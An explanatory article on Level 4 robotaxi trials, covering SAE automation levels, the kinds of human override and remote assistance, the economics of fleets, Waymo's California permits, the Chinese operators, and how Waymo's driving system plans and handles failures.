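# Level 4 robotaxi trials and the role of human override

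## What Level 4 means and what a human can override

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car driven by an automated driving system (ADS), which consists of hardware and software. Robotaxis either operate at Level 4 on a six-level scale of driving automation or are being tested towards it. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set limits of place, road type, speed and weather, and when something fails, it reaches a safe stop without needing a person to take over. Waymo, the leading provider, had about 3,000 robotaxis in March 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

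People can still intervene in these cars. During tests, an employee may sit at the wheel. A passenger can press a button to end the ride, a remote worker can suggest a path around an obstacle, and a technician can get in and move a stalled car. These are all manual overrides, in which a human replaces or cancels what the ADS is doing. They differ greatly in what the human can see and how soon the action takes effect. An override that comes late, or from someone with a poor view, can leave the car in more danger than before.

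### The driving task, its limits and the fallback

The scale comes from J3016, a voluntary standard that SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued in 2014. SAE wrote the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It starts from the driving task, meaning the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying whatever is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others.

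This scheme divides driving into three layers. Strategic decisions cover whether, when and where to travel. Tactical decisions cover how to handle traffic, such as when to change lanes and how fast to go. The operational layer consists of split-second corrections to steering and speed. The driving task includes the tactical and operational layers but not the strategic one.

An automated system performs this task only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. These can include geography, road type, speed, weather, light and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that may run only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The ODD matters as much as the level number. Driverless airport shuttles have met the definition of Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers, while a Level 3 system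 on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The manufacturer sets the ODD, and may do so for business reasons as well as technical ones.

A fallback is the response when the ADS fails or the car leaves its ODD. A human who performs the fallback may keep driving, but an ADS must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Parking on the shoulder with hazard lights flashing meets this definition. Stopping in the lane can also meet it, depending on the failure and the surroundings, so a car can satisfy the Level 4 requirement while blocking a street.

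As a last resort, the vehicle may have a separate function that stops it wherever it is if a total loss of power or computing disables the ADS itself. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as part of the fallback.

### Who watches the road and who performs the fallback

Levels 0 and 1 leave all or most of the driving to a human. From Level 2 up, the system both steers and controls speed, and the levels differ in what a person must still do.

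| Level | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | Limited ODD | When a person asks to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Human driver, continually | Human driver | Yes | System disengages at once |
| 3 | ADS | A human who stays ready to respond | Yes | ADS disengages at once |
| 4 | ADS | ADS | Yes | ADS may delay, or the car may offer no way to drive it |
| 5 | ADS | ADS | No | As at Level 4 |

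SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a revision that clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. SAE revised the standard again in September 2026 and reworded its short labels for the levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) labels Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Under the Level 3 label, human driving is "needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

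Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, about 13 metres a second, in rain that its ODD allows, when a forward radar fails.

At Level 2, the driver should already be watching the road. The system may show a warning and switch off at once, or it may carry on without detecting the fault. Either way, the driver has to take over steering and braking immediately.

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may be looking elsewhere when the ADS issues an alert, which the standard calls a request to intervene. The ADS then slows the car, and SAE International expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds. At a steady 30 mph, the car would travel 67 metres in five seconds. The person then drives on or pulls over. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane, but Level 3 does not guarantee that it will.

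At Level 4, nobody has to respond when a sensor fails. The ADS relies on its remaining sensors, perhaps at a lower speed, turns on the hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. If someone is in the driver's seat, the ADS may prompt them to take the wheel and continue the trip, but the car will stop even if they are asleep. If the rain had become heavy enough to take the car outside its ODD, the ADS would have followed the same sequence even with every sensor working.

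### Retained controls are a design choice

A Level 4 ADS must be able to perform the fallback alone. Its makers may let a person take over, but SAE International notes that they may also disallow this to reduce the risk of a crash. Level 5 differs only in having no ODD, so the ADS can drive wherever, and in whatever conditions, a typically skilled human could. The levels are defined by the division of work between the human and the ADS, and a car at either level may be built with or without a steering wheel. The common description of Level 4 as the level where a human can still override the car, with Level 5 kept for cars that have no steering wheel, is therefore mistaken.

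If a Level 4 car has a steering wheel, the occupant has less right to take immediate control than at the lower levels. A Level 3 system must hand over on request because its user has to be able to take over at any moment, even for a fault that the ADS may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system does not depend on the user in this way, so it may delay the handover until it is safe. SAE International gives the example of a car in a tight curve, which may release the steering only gradually, as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged. Another example is a car in a high-speed convoy with small gaps between vehicles. The ADS may leave the convoy before handing over, because a human might not be able to drive safely in it.

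US vehicle law also treats a vehicle's controls separately from its automation. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which govern vehicle equipment and performance. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) restates the legal definition of manually operated driving controls: a system that lets an occupant steer the vehicle or manage its speed continuously and in real time, placed where an occupant can use it, whether or not anyone is doing so. This definition includes an unused steering wheel but excludes a stop button.

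The agency adds that a vehicle meant only for automated driving may have such controls because a company converted it from a conventional car or because it needs them for some specialised use. Seven years earlier, NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) had also distinguished between vehicles dedicated to automated driving that had manual controls and those that did not. The robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, has no manual controls.

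### The forms of override

SAE International discourages statements such as "the driver has control", because the technical, legal and everyday meanings of "control" differ. "Override" is similarly ambiguous, and is precise only if the writer specifies what the person can see, how long the delay is, and which layer of driving the person takes over.

**A person at the wheel** has the fullest override. This may be a safety driver, an employee whom the company expects to take over during tests, or an ordinary occupant in a car that allows it. They see the road directly, can feel a burst tyre or a pull to one side, and can steer or brake with no delay beyond their own reaction time. When they intervene, they take over both the tactical and operational layers of driving. The override is fast only if they are paying attention. The standard assigns roles by design, so a driver who has stopped watching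 still has the role of driver but can't take over quickly.

**A passenger's stop request** goes through the ADS. The rider pulls a lever, presses a button, taps an app or makes a call, and the ADS then looks for a place to stop, or stops in its path if it finds none. The rider can see through the windows but may not be looking ahead, and has no duty to. The rider makes only the strategic decision of whether the trip should continue, while the ADS still steers and brakes. A rider can make the request within a second of noticing trouble, but the stop takes as long as the ADS needs to carry it out. An employee who can stop the car from the passenger seat but cannot drive it normally, such as a Tesla safety monitor, is closer to a passenger making a stop request than to a safety driver.

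**Remote assistance** is advice from a distant worker to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In one of SAE International's examples, unannounced roadworks block a car, and the worker supplies a new path around them. In another, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the worker sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to go on. Under the standard, the ADS performs the complete driving task throughout. That seems slightly overstated in the second example, because classifying objects is one of the listed parts of the driving task and the worker did it. Still, the worker steps in only for a particular event, and the ADS still has to steer, brake and avoid whatever else is in the road.

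The worker sees only what the cameras and the data link deliver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. If the video and the returning advice are equally delayed, a car at 30 mph covers four to seven metres in that time, not counting the time the worker needs to look and think. The delay hardly matters for a car that has already stopped and is waiting. Waymo told the US senator Ed Markey in a letter, reported by The Verge, that the exchanges "typically last only seconds".

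Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That ratio works only if most cars need no help at any given moment. Outsiders cannot check how often cars need help because none of the seven companies that answered Markey's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene, Axios reported.

Waymo's robotaxis can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and all seven companies told Senator Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office (2026) doubted this, citing an investigation of a Waymo incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US board that investigates transport accidents. The doubt is serious because the case for letting one worker advise dozens of cars depends on the ADS catching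 the worker's mistakes.

In **remote driving**, a distant worker controls the steering, brakes or accelerator in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. The worker has the same view as in remote assistance but must now notice hazards and respond to them, so any delay adds to the distance the car travels before it reacts. Senator Markey's office found that companies are setting their own limits on acceptable delay.

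SAE International classes a system as Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, however rarely that happens. A Level 4 vehicle may still have a remote driver for other purposes. The standard gives the example of a campus delivery vehicle that fails, parks itself at the roadside, and then returns to its yard under remote driving. This is consistent with Level 4 because the ADS completes the fallback without help before the remote driving begins.

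Waymo says its remote assistance staff do not steer or drive. However, The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could in principle move a stopped vehicle. Waymo told Markey that remote staff had never done so in US on-road operations, Interaksyon reported. If a worker did steer and brake the car, even for a few metres, that would be remote driving under SAE International's definition, whatever the worker's job title.

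**A responder or technician who moves a stopped car** has the best view of the scene but is usually the slowest of the five to act, because someone has to reach the vehicle first. Once the ADS has disengaged, this person takes over the whole driving task for a short distance. The standard allows for a human to drive a dedicated automated vehicle temporarily, to deal with a system failure or a brief departure from the ODD, or to move it around a yard. This is simple if the car has a wheel and pedals; otherwise the crew needs a tow truck, a remote driver or a special device. A police officer who only announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign changes the conditions to which the ADS must respond, but is not driving the car in SAE International's terms. The outcome depends on whether the ADS interprets those conditions correctly.

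A sixth, slower form of override is **the order that halts a fleet**, which a regulator may issue or the operator may decide on alone. J3016 has no term for this order, but it does define the work the order affects, in which fleet staff engage the ADS before a vehicle enters service and disengage it afterwards. Whoever gives the order works from incident reports and data, without seeing the street, and cannot rescue a car in the middle of a manoeuvre. The order replaces one strategic decision, whether the vehicles go out at all, for every car at once. It is the only one of the six forms that can deal with a fault common to the whole fleet before the next car meets the same situation.

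### Level 4 with a safety driver still at the wheel

A company can describe a test car as Level 4 while an employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over and sometimes doing so. Under SAE International's classification, the manufacturer assigns a system's level according to the design it intends for production, and no test or set of tests can conclusively establish that level from outside. SAE therefore calls it incorrect to class such a car as Level 2 simply because a test driver has to supervise it.

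One reasonable argument for the convention is that the level describes the role the finished system will leave to people. If the level depended on whether a test driver was present, the same software would change from Level 2 to Level 4 when the driver got out, even though what its makers had built it to do had not changed.

A Level 4 designation is not evidence of how well a system performs. A prototype whose safety driver intervenes every few miles and a car that has carried passengers for years with an empty front seat can both be Level 4. Poor performance on the road doesn't automatically lower the level. SAE International's J3016 imposes no requirements, and the summary of the 2026 edition describes it as a taxonomy, "not a safety standard". Evidence that a system can do without its safety driver has to come from its driving record and from what happens once the company removes the driver.

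Until then the safety of the test depends partly on the employee. In July 2026 SAE International published a procedure for examining and certifying the skills of these drivers, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Without a safety driver, safety depends more on the other overrides. In a report, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that a driverless vehicle needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel, and that the rules should depend on the autonomy a company "has achieved". Two cars with the same Level 4 design would then face different rules while only one of them had a safety driver.

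## Why ride-hailing fleets came before private Level 4 cars

The definition of Level 4 does not depend on who owns the car, so a family could in principle buy one and sleep on the way to work. But nearly every Level 4 car carrying passengers by late 2026 belonged to a fleet. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of its yearly survey of electric vehicles, reports that the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 cars in around 20 cities. Private buyers got driver assistance instead. About half of the new cars sold that year could steer and control their speed at Level 2, with the driver still responsible.

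Carmakers did try to sell Level 3 systems to private owners. Mercedes-Benz offered one that drove in dense motorway traffic and good weather at up to 95 km/h and gave the driver ten seconds' warning before handing back control, a handover that Level 4 fleets avoid. The company dropped the system from its latest model update in early 2026 in favour of an advanced Level 2 system with wider uses, and BMW reportedly plans a similar change. The IEA points to the cost of redundant hardware and to rules that differ by country, though China granted its first local permits for Level 3 models in 2025.

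### A dispatcher can refuse a trip

A robotaxi rider enters a pickup point and destination before a car sets out. The operator's software can check both points, the roads between them, the time of day and the weather against the operational design domain (ODD), and decline the trip if any falls outside it. The rider loses little, because an ordinary taxi can usually make the journey.

Limits on where and when a car can drive itself matter more to a private owner than to a fleet. An owner expects the car to reach a relative in another county and to get home after snow starts falling. If the ADS covers only one city, the maker must either keep the steering wheel and pedals or leave the owner stranded at the boundary. An owner who may have to take the wheel still needs a licence and must be fit to drive, so the car offers little to people who cannot drive.

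An operator can also widen the ODD in steps. Waymo opened its Dallas service in February 2026 to people on an interest list, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and admitted everyone on 4 August. On that day Waymo (2026) described driverless testing on the city's freeways as the last step before offering those routes to the public. The company can narrow the ODD too. In 2026 it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months while city rides continued. Under the same restriction, the owner of a private Level 4 car who commutes by freeway would have lost the car's main use.

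When the operator refuses a trip, it overrides the strategic layer before anyone is in the vehicle, so nobody has to react quickly.

### What the hardware costs per mile

In February 2026 Waymo reported that its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 190 miles and 19 rides per car per day. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year, a round figure for the United States, averages 33 miles a day.

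Suppose sensors and computers add $30,000 to the price of either car. The table below divides that sum by the miles driven. Its last two rows count only the robotaxi miles that carry a passenger. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), an analysis of state data, reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

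| Assumption | Private car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware lasts five years; all miles count | 50 cents a mile | 9 cents a mile |
| Hardware lasts five years; only miles with a passenger count | 50 cents a mile | 17 cents a mile |
| Hardware lasts ten years in the private car and three in the robotaxi; only miles with a passenger count | 25 cents a mile | 28 cents a mile |

The fleet's advantage is nearly sixfold in the first row and disappears by the last. A robotaxi would cover about 347,000 miles in five years, and its sensors might not last that long. Spreading the cost over many rides therefore helps most when hardware becomes obsolete before it wears out, as was broadly true in the early years. Waymo's converted Jaguar carried 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000, whereas the IEA estimates that Waymo's newer vehicles, which have fewer sensors, cost around $70,000. The fleet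 is still changing. In August 2026, Waymo opened its Ojai vans to all riders in three cities (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

The stronger economic argument is that a robotaxi's hardware replaces a paid driver, who accounts for over half the cost of an ordinary taxi service. A fleet therefore saves money on every ride, while private motorists already drive themselves for free, so an ADS saves them only time. Even if the hardware lasts just three years, it costs about $1.44 a ride, well below what a human driver would need to earn for the same trip.

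Cheaper hardware weakens the case for fleets. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, announced in 2025 that it could build its whole RT6 robotaxi for under $30,000, partly because the price of lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, had fallen steeply. If automation added only $5,000 to the price of a private car, it would cost the owner about four cents a mile over ten years. Tesla, which uses only cameras, plans to sell its Cybercab to private buyers. If private Level 4 cars stay rare even at such prices, the reason will be something other than sensor costs.

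### One company maintains the cars and answers for them

A fleet car returns to a depot, where staff can clean the lenses, check sensor alignment and replace worn parts on a fixed schedule, whereas private owners put off servicing. An operator also knows which software each car runs, can update the whole fleet, and can keep a car off the road until it is repaired. A carmaker can send updates to private customers too, but it needs each owner's cooperation for a physical repair and would struggle to make thousands of households stop using their cars.

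Remote assistance favours fleets for a similar reason. Companies did not tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, but Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California's data at which remote staff helped a Waymo car in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a robotaxi driving 190 miles a day would need help about once a day, and a private car about once every six days. A fleet operator can pay for a support centre out of fares, but the seller of a private car would have to keep one open day and night for as long as its customers kept their vehicles.

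Liability is also simpler when one company designs the ADS, maintains the car and sends it out. After a crash involving a private car, the maker could blame the owner for a dirty sensor or a missed update. A fleet's insurer can set the premium from a single claims record. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the quarterly results of a Chinese developer of robotaxis and trucks, reports that the yearly premium for each of the company's latest robotaxis fell by 19% on renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. The company attributes the fall to its safety record. Premiums also depend on the value of the car and on how much an insurer wants the business, so the discount is only indirect evidence of safety.

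Central control also has a drawback. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a fault in the cloud system of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, left cars stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China, with passengers inside. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that about a hundred cars stopped. One passenger said they pressed the emergency button several times but the system ended each call, and that they rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. Rescue staff were slow to arrive.

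The passengers had a form of override, but it connected them to a support team that many other stranded riders probably needed at the same time. A help centre staffed for scattered requests can have far too few people when one fault stops many cars at once. Private cars of different makes, with no shared server, would not all have stopped that evening.

The same central control made the service easy to halt. Apollo Go suspended commercial rides throughout Wuhan the next day and had returned to three districts by 3 August. San Vicente reports that Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July.

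### Repeated driving in one area

Waymo's four million miles a week are about what 17,300 private cars would drive at 12,000 miles a year each. Those miles fall within a few cities, so Waymo's cars pass the same junctions many times, in different light and traffic. If one car handles a junction badly, engineers can examine the recording, change the software and see how the next cars behave there.

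Carmakers with millions of Level 2 cars on the road collect data from far more miles than any robotaxi company. But a person supervises each of those cars and may step in before a mistake becomes visible, so the recordings are useful for training but weaker evidence of what the system would do alone.

California's figures are consistent with learning from experience but don't prove it. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, counting even minor contact, down from 291 in the previous quarter. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable data. Hubbard notes that collisions per ride also fell, so the extra driving without passengers doesn't explain the whole improvement. The mix of roads also changed during the quarter, because freeway service returned only gradually from the end of July.

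### Waymo's path through California's permits

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and tested its cars for years with safety drivers. Waymo began tests with nobody at the wheel in 2017 in Arizona, which had no comparable series of permits. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

California took longer because two agencies had to give approval. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them.

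| Date | Permit | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | DMV testing permit | Tests with a safety driver |
| October 2018 | DMV driverless testing permit | Tests with nobody at the wheel |
| July 2019 | CPUC pilot permit, with safety driver | Free passenger rides |
| September 2021 | DMV deployment permit | Service beyond testing, at first with a safety driver |
| February 2022 | CPUC deployment permit, with safety driver | Paid rides |
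| November 2022 | CPUC driverless pilot permit | Free rides with nobody at the wheel |
| August 2023 | CPUC driverless deployment permit | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel |

Driverless rides for paying passengers in San Francisco thus came almost three years after the public launch in Phoenix. Some of that gap arose because the city's streets are harder to drive, not because of its regulators. The sequence gave both agencies repeated chances to refuse, and Waymo had to demonstrate its system with a safety driver before it could carry the public without one. A regulator can take a handful of fleet operators through these stages but could hardly do the same with each private owner.

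Waymo also needed permission for its later growth in California. In mid-August 2026 the CPUC approved an expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, 18 counties in all. Within weeks Waymo was opening San Diego, Denver and Tampa. That brought its service to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), while *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) listed 13 metropolitan areas. On 14 October Waymo (2026) opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app. Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

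By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week. In California it averaged about 357,000 a week in September, a state record, although the state's total for the quarter, 4.08 million, was 3% lower than in the previous quarter.

Waymo uses safety drivers whenever it enters a new place, even after years of driverless service elsewhere. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the first step there as mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

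### The Chinese operators

Apollo Go, one of the three main Chinese services, had operations or tests in 30 cities by October 2026. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, an account of Baidu's results, that the service drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter and over 390 million in total by the end of October. The quarterly figure is about 21 million miles, compared with 33.3 million for Waymo in California alone, though Apollo Go was still rebuilding its Wuhan service at the time. Apollo Go also runs a driverless commercial service in Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong.

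Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. In Guangzhou it has joined two zones into one service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres. Its expansion into Europe has followed the usual order, starting with a ride-hailing service in Zagreb, Croatia, in April 2026, followed by driverless trial rides for invited passengers in September.

WeRide had over 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) puts the average for its robotaxis in China at 21 trips a day, which is close to Waymo's 19.

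WeRide and Pony AI are also sharing with partners the work that a single operator would otherwise do. Abroad, WeRide supplies the technology and remote support, while local partners buy the cars and handle other operations. Pony AI sells robotaxis to partners under a similar arrangement. This lets both companies grow with less capital, but the business that cleans the sensors may no longer be the one that wrote the software or employs the remote staff. Who must act and who is liable then depends partly on contracts.

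### Losses, motorways and trucks

Despite the economic case for fleets, the companies running them still lose money. Pony AI made an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, and spent $60.1 million on research. WeRide lost 310 million yuan ($46 million) on revenue of 321 million and spent 1.45 times its revenue on research, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). The IEA finds that robotaxi rides also still cost passengers more than other ride-hailing in both the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed.

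Both companies say their cars have reached positive unit economics in Guangzhou, meaning that a car there brings in more than the costs assigned to it. Pony AI has reported the same for Shenzhen. The Chinese business analysis *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (虎嗅网, 2026) points out that this measure leaves out central research, the cost of starting in new cities and expansion abroad. At its current gross margin, Pony AI would need nearly ten times its current revenue to cover its operating expenses.

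WeRide's claim is harder to assess because the company did not publish its profit per car. Its robotaxi revenue for the quarter was just over 100 million yuan, and more than 90% of that came from abroad, leaving roughly 10 million yuan for China. About 500 cars would earn that much in a quarter if each made 21 trips a day at an assumed 10 yuan a trip. WeRide has some 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, so either the average of 21 trips covers only part of the Chinese fleet, or WeRide records very little revenue per trip.

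These losses are evidence against the idea that Level 4 is already a good business, but weaker evidence against the idea that fleets had to come first, because a maker of private cars would face much of the same research cost. Pony AI's operating expenses rose only 3% in a year in which its quarterly revenue rose 75%, which is consistent with most of its costs being fixed. The main disadvantage of a fleet is that the operator must buy the cars. S&P Global Mobility observes that ordinary ride-hailing grows by signing up drivers who bring their own. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 after heavy losses, and by early 2026 was again committing hundreds of millions of dollars to secure vehicles.

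Motorways have no junctions or pedestrians, and the IEA considers automated driving more mature on them than in dense cities. It therefore seems that private cars that drove themselves only on motorways should have come first. In a sense they did, as Level 3 systems such as the one from Mercedes, but those cars still relied on a person as the fallback.

The fallback is harder on motorways than in cities, even though the traffic is simpler. A car at 65 mph has nearly five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and if it stops in its lane, it may be hit from behind at full speed. In a city, the same stop is more likely to block the street. A car limited to motorways would also leave its owner to drive at both ends of the journey.

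A truck running between two depots beside a motorway largely avoids that last problem, and driverless trucks have advanced alongside robotaxis. The first began commercial work on US public roads in 2025. Pony AI's truck services brought in $18.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than its robotaxis did. In 2024 they had brought in over five times as much as the robotaxis, according to 虎嗅网.

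Trucking therefore undermines the claim that carrying passengers was the natural first use of Level 4, but it fits the case for fleets, because a haulage company also chooses the routes, maintains the vehicles and saves a driver's wages. The same reasons apply to the roughly 1,800 Level 4 vehicles in WeRide's fleet that are not robotaxis, including street sweepers and a shuttle bus at Zurich airport that now runs without a safety operator on board.

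## How a Waymo car completes a trip with no one driving

A Waymo trip starts after the company's software checks the request against the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the ODD, and Waymo (2024) attached a statement and map of it to a passenger safety filing.

Waymo can narrow these limits within hours. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It then issued a recall because its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads without stopping.

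### From the map to the steering

Once a car sets out, it has to work out which lane it is in. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres among tall buildings, more than the width of a lane, so the car matches what its sensors detect against a detailed stored map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", meaning an expectation that fresh evidence can correct. Because the map already holds the permanent layout, the onboard computer is free to deal with a detour or a temporary stop sign.

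The newest cars carry Waymo's sixth-generation hardware, which Waymo (2026) cleared for driverless operation in February 2026. It has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while the converted Jaguars have 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. The new hardware also includes external microphones. Waymo (2024) said the overlapping sensors have a range of up to 500 metres, or about 45 seconds of driving at 25 mph.

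Each type of sensor makes up for a weakness in the others. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely but cannot distinguish a red light from a green one. Cameras capture the color of traffic lights and the text on signs, but rain or fog obscures their view. Radar works in rain and fog and measures how fast objects are moving.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the software turns these signals into a path. One part of the model, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce a list of objects and numerical summaries for later stages. Another part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, works from camera images and handles rare scenes that call for general knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lanes around it may be clear, but the vision-language model can signal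 that the car should turn round or take another route. This model is too slow to control a car in real time and poor at judging space, so it supplies hints while the encoder handles immediate reactions.

Both parts feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories (paths with a planned speed at each point) for the car. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists the car's recent history as an input. It makes sense for one component to handle both prediction and planning because they depend on each other. For example, whether a cyclist pulls out may depend on whether the car slows down.

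A separate validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended this design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Some competitors rely on a single end-to-end model that converts images directly into steering commands. Thirumalai objects that even the best models hallucinate, and a car on the road cannot start over after a mistake. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but keeps intermediate results, such as objects and lanes, in a form that other software can inspect.

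The protection depends on how independent the check is. If the validation layer works from the encoder's list of objects, it can reject a bad plan but will not detect a pedestrian the encoder missed. Neither of Waymo's two posts specifies whether the layer has any perception of its own.

Once a trajectory passes, control software turns it into steering, braking and acceleration, and keeps correcting for any difference between the car's planned and actual positions. The whole cycle repeats until the drop-off, when the ADS finds a place to stop and the rider gets out. The rider can also ask to stop early. Afterwards, the empty car drives to its next pickup or back to a depot.

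Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour quickly enough for the car's onboard computer. Much of this training takes place in a simulator, where the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does. Another model, the Critic, searches simulated and real drives for bad behaviour, and engineers use the results to produce corrected examples. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they could share a blind spot. This is one reason the record on real roads matters.

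### A double-parked van

Suppose a delivery van stops in front of a Waymo car on a street with one lane in each direction and a 25 mph limit, while another car approaches in the opposite lane.

The ADS first has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in a queue, because overtaking a queue would be wrong. Lidar shows the van's outline and the empty road beyond it, radar shows that it is stationary, and the cameras pick up its hazard lights and an open rear door. If the map shows no traffic signal nearby, a queue is even less likely.

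The system next predicts what other road users will do. The oncoming car will probably keep its current speed, the van may pull away, and the van's driver may step out from behind it. The decoder can then generate at least two trajectories, one in which the Waymo waits behind the van and one in which it goes round.

The Waymo car needs no human to decide when to pass the van or to carry out the pass. Passing might mean spending 40 metres in the oncoming lane. At 15 mph this takes six seconds, in which an oncoming car travelling at 25 mph covers 67 metres. The two cars need at least 107 metres between them when the pass begins, plus a margin. If the gap is only 80 metres, the validation layer should reject the pass, and the Waymo car waits. It may also shift sideways within its lane to see past the van. When the oncoming car has gone by and the road is clear, the ADS pulls out slowly, leaves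 room for the van's door to open, and returns to its lane.

The car might request help if waiting did not resolve the problem or if the evidence conflicted. For example, the van might be behind a row of cones that could mean the whole street is closed, or a worker might be waving in a way the ADS cannot interpret. A remote worker could then confirm that the van is parked or suggest a path. The ADS would still have to choose when to go, because a gap of a few seconds leaves little time for a video delay and a person's reaction.

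A car may also call for remote help when it already has a rule for the situation. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they can still request a confirmation check, according to Smart Cities Dive. The number of calls therefore depends partly on how cautious Waymo has made the software, and California's figure of 4.9 remotely assisted stops per 1,000 miles is not a count of situations in which the car needed help.

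### What happens when something fails

A Waymo car has no driver to take over, so if something fails, it needs enough working equipment to stop safely. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems* lists redundant steering and braking, backup power and computing, and sensors with overlapping fields of view. Waymo asks the manufacturer to fit the duplicate brake and steering actuators, then tests how they perform under faults.

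The car diagnoses itself mainly with a second computer that runs in the background throughout the trip. If this computer detects that the primary one has failed, it brings the car to a stop. From 30 mph, with gentle braking of two metres per second squared, the car stops in about seven seconds and 45 metres. The backup therefore needs a reliable path for only a short distance and does not have to be able to finish the trip.

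Where the car should stop depends on what still works and what is around it. Stopping in the lane requires the least working equipment, but leaves the car where others may hit it. The ADS can pull over only if the steering works and it has a good view to the side and behind. Driving on to a safer place, such as the far side of a junction, gets the car out of the way but keeps it moving for longer with a damaged system. Driving on might be justified if one camera fails and others cover the same area, but not after a major loss of perception.

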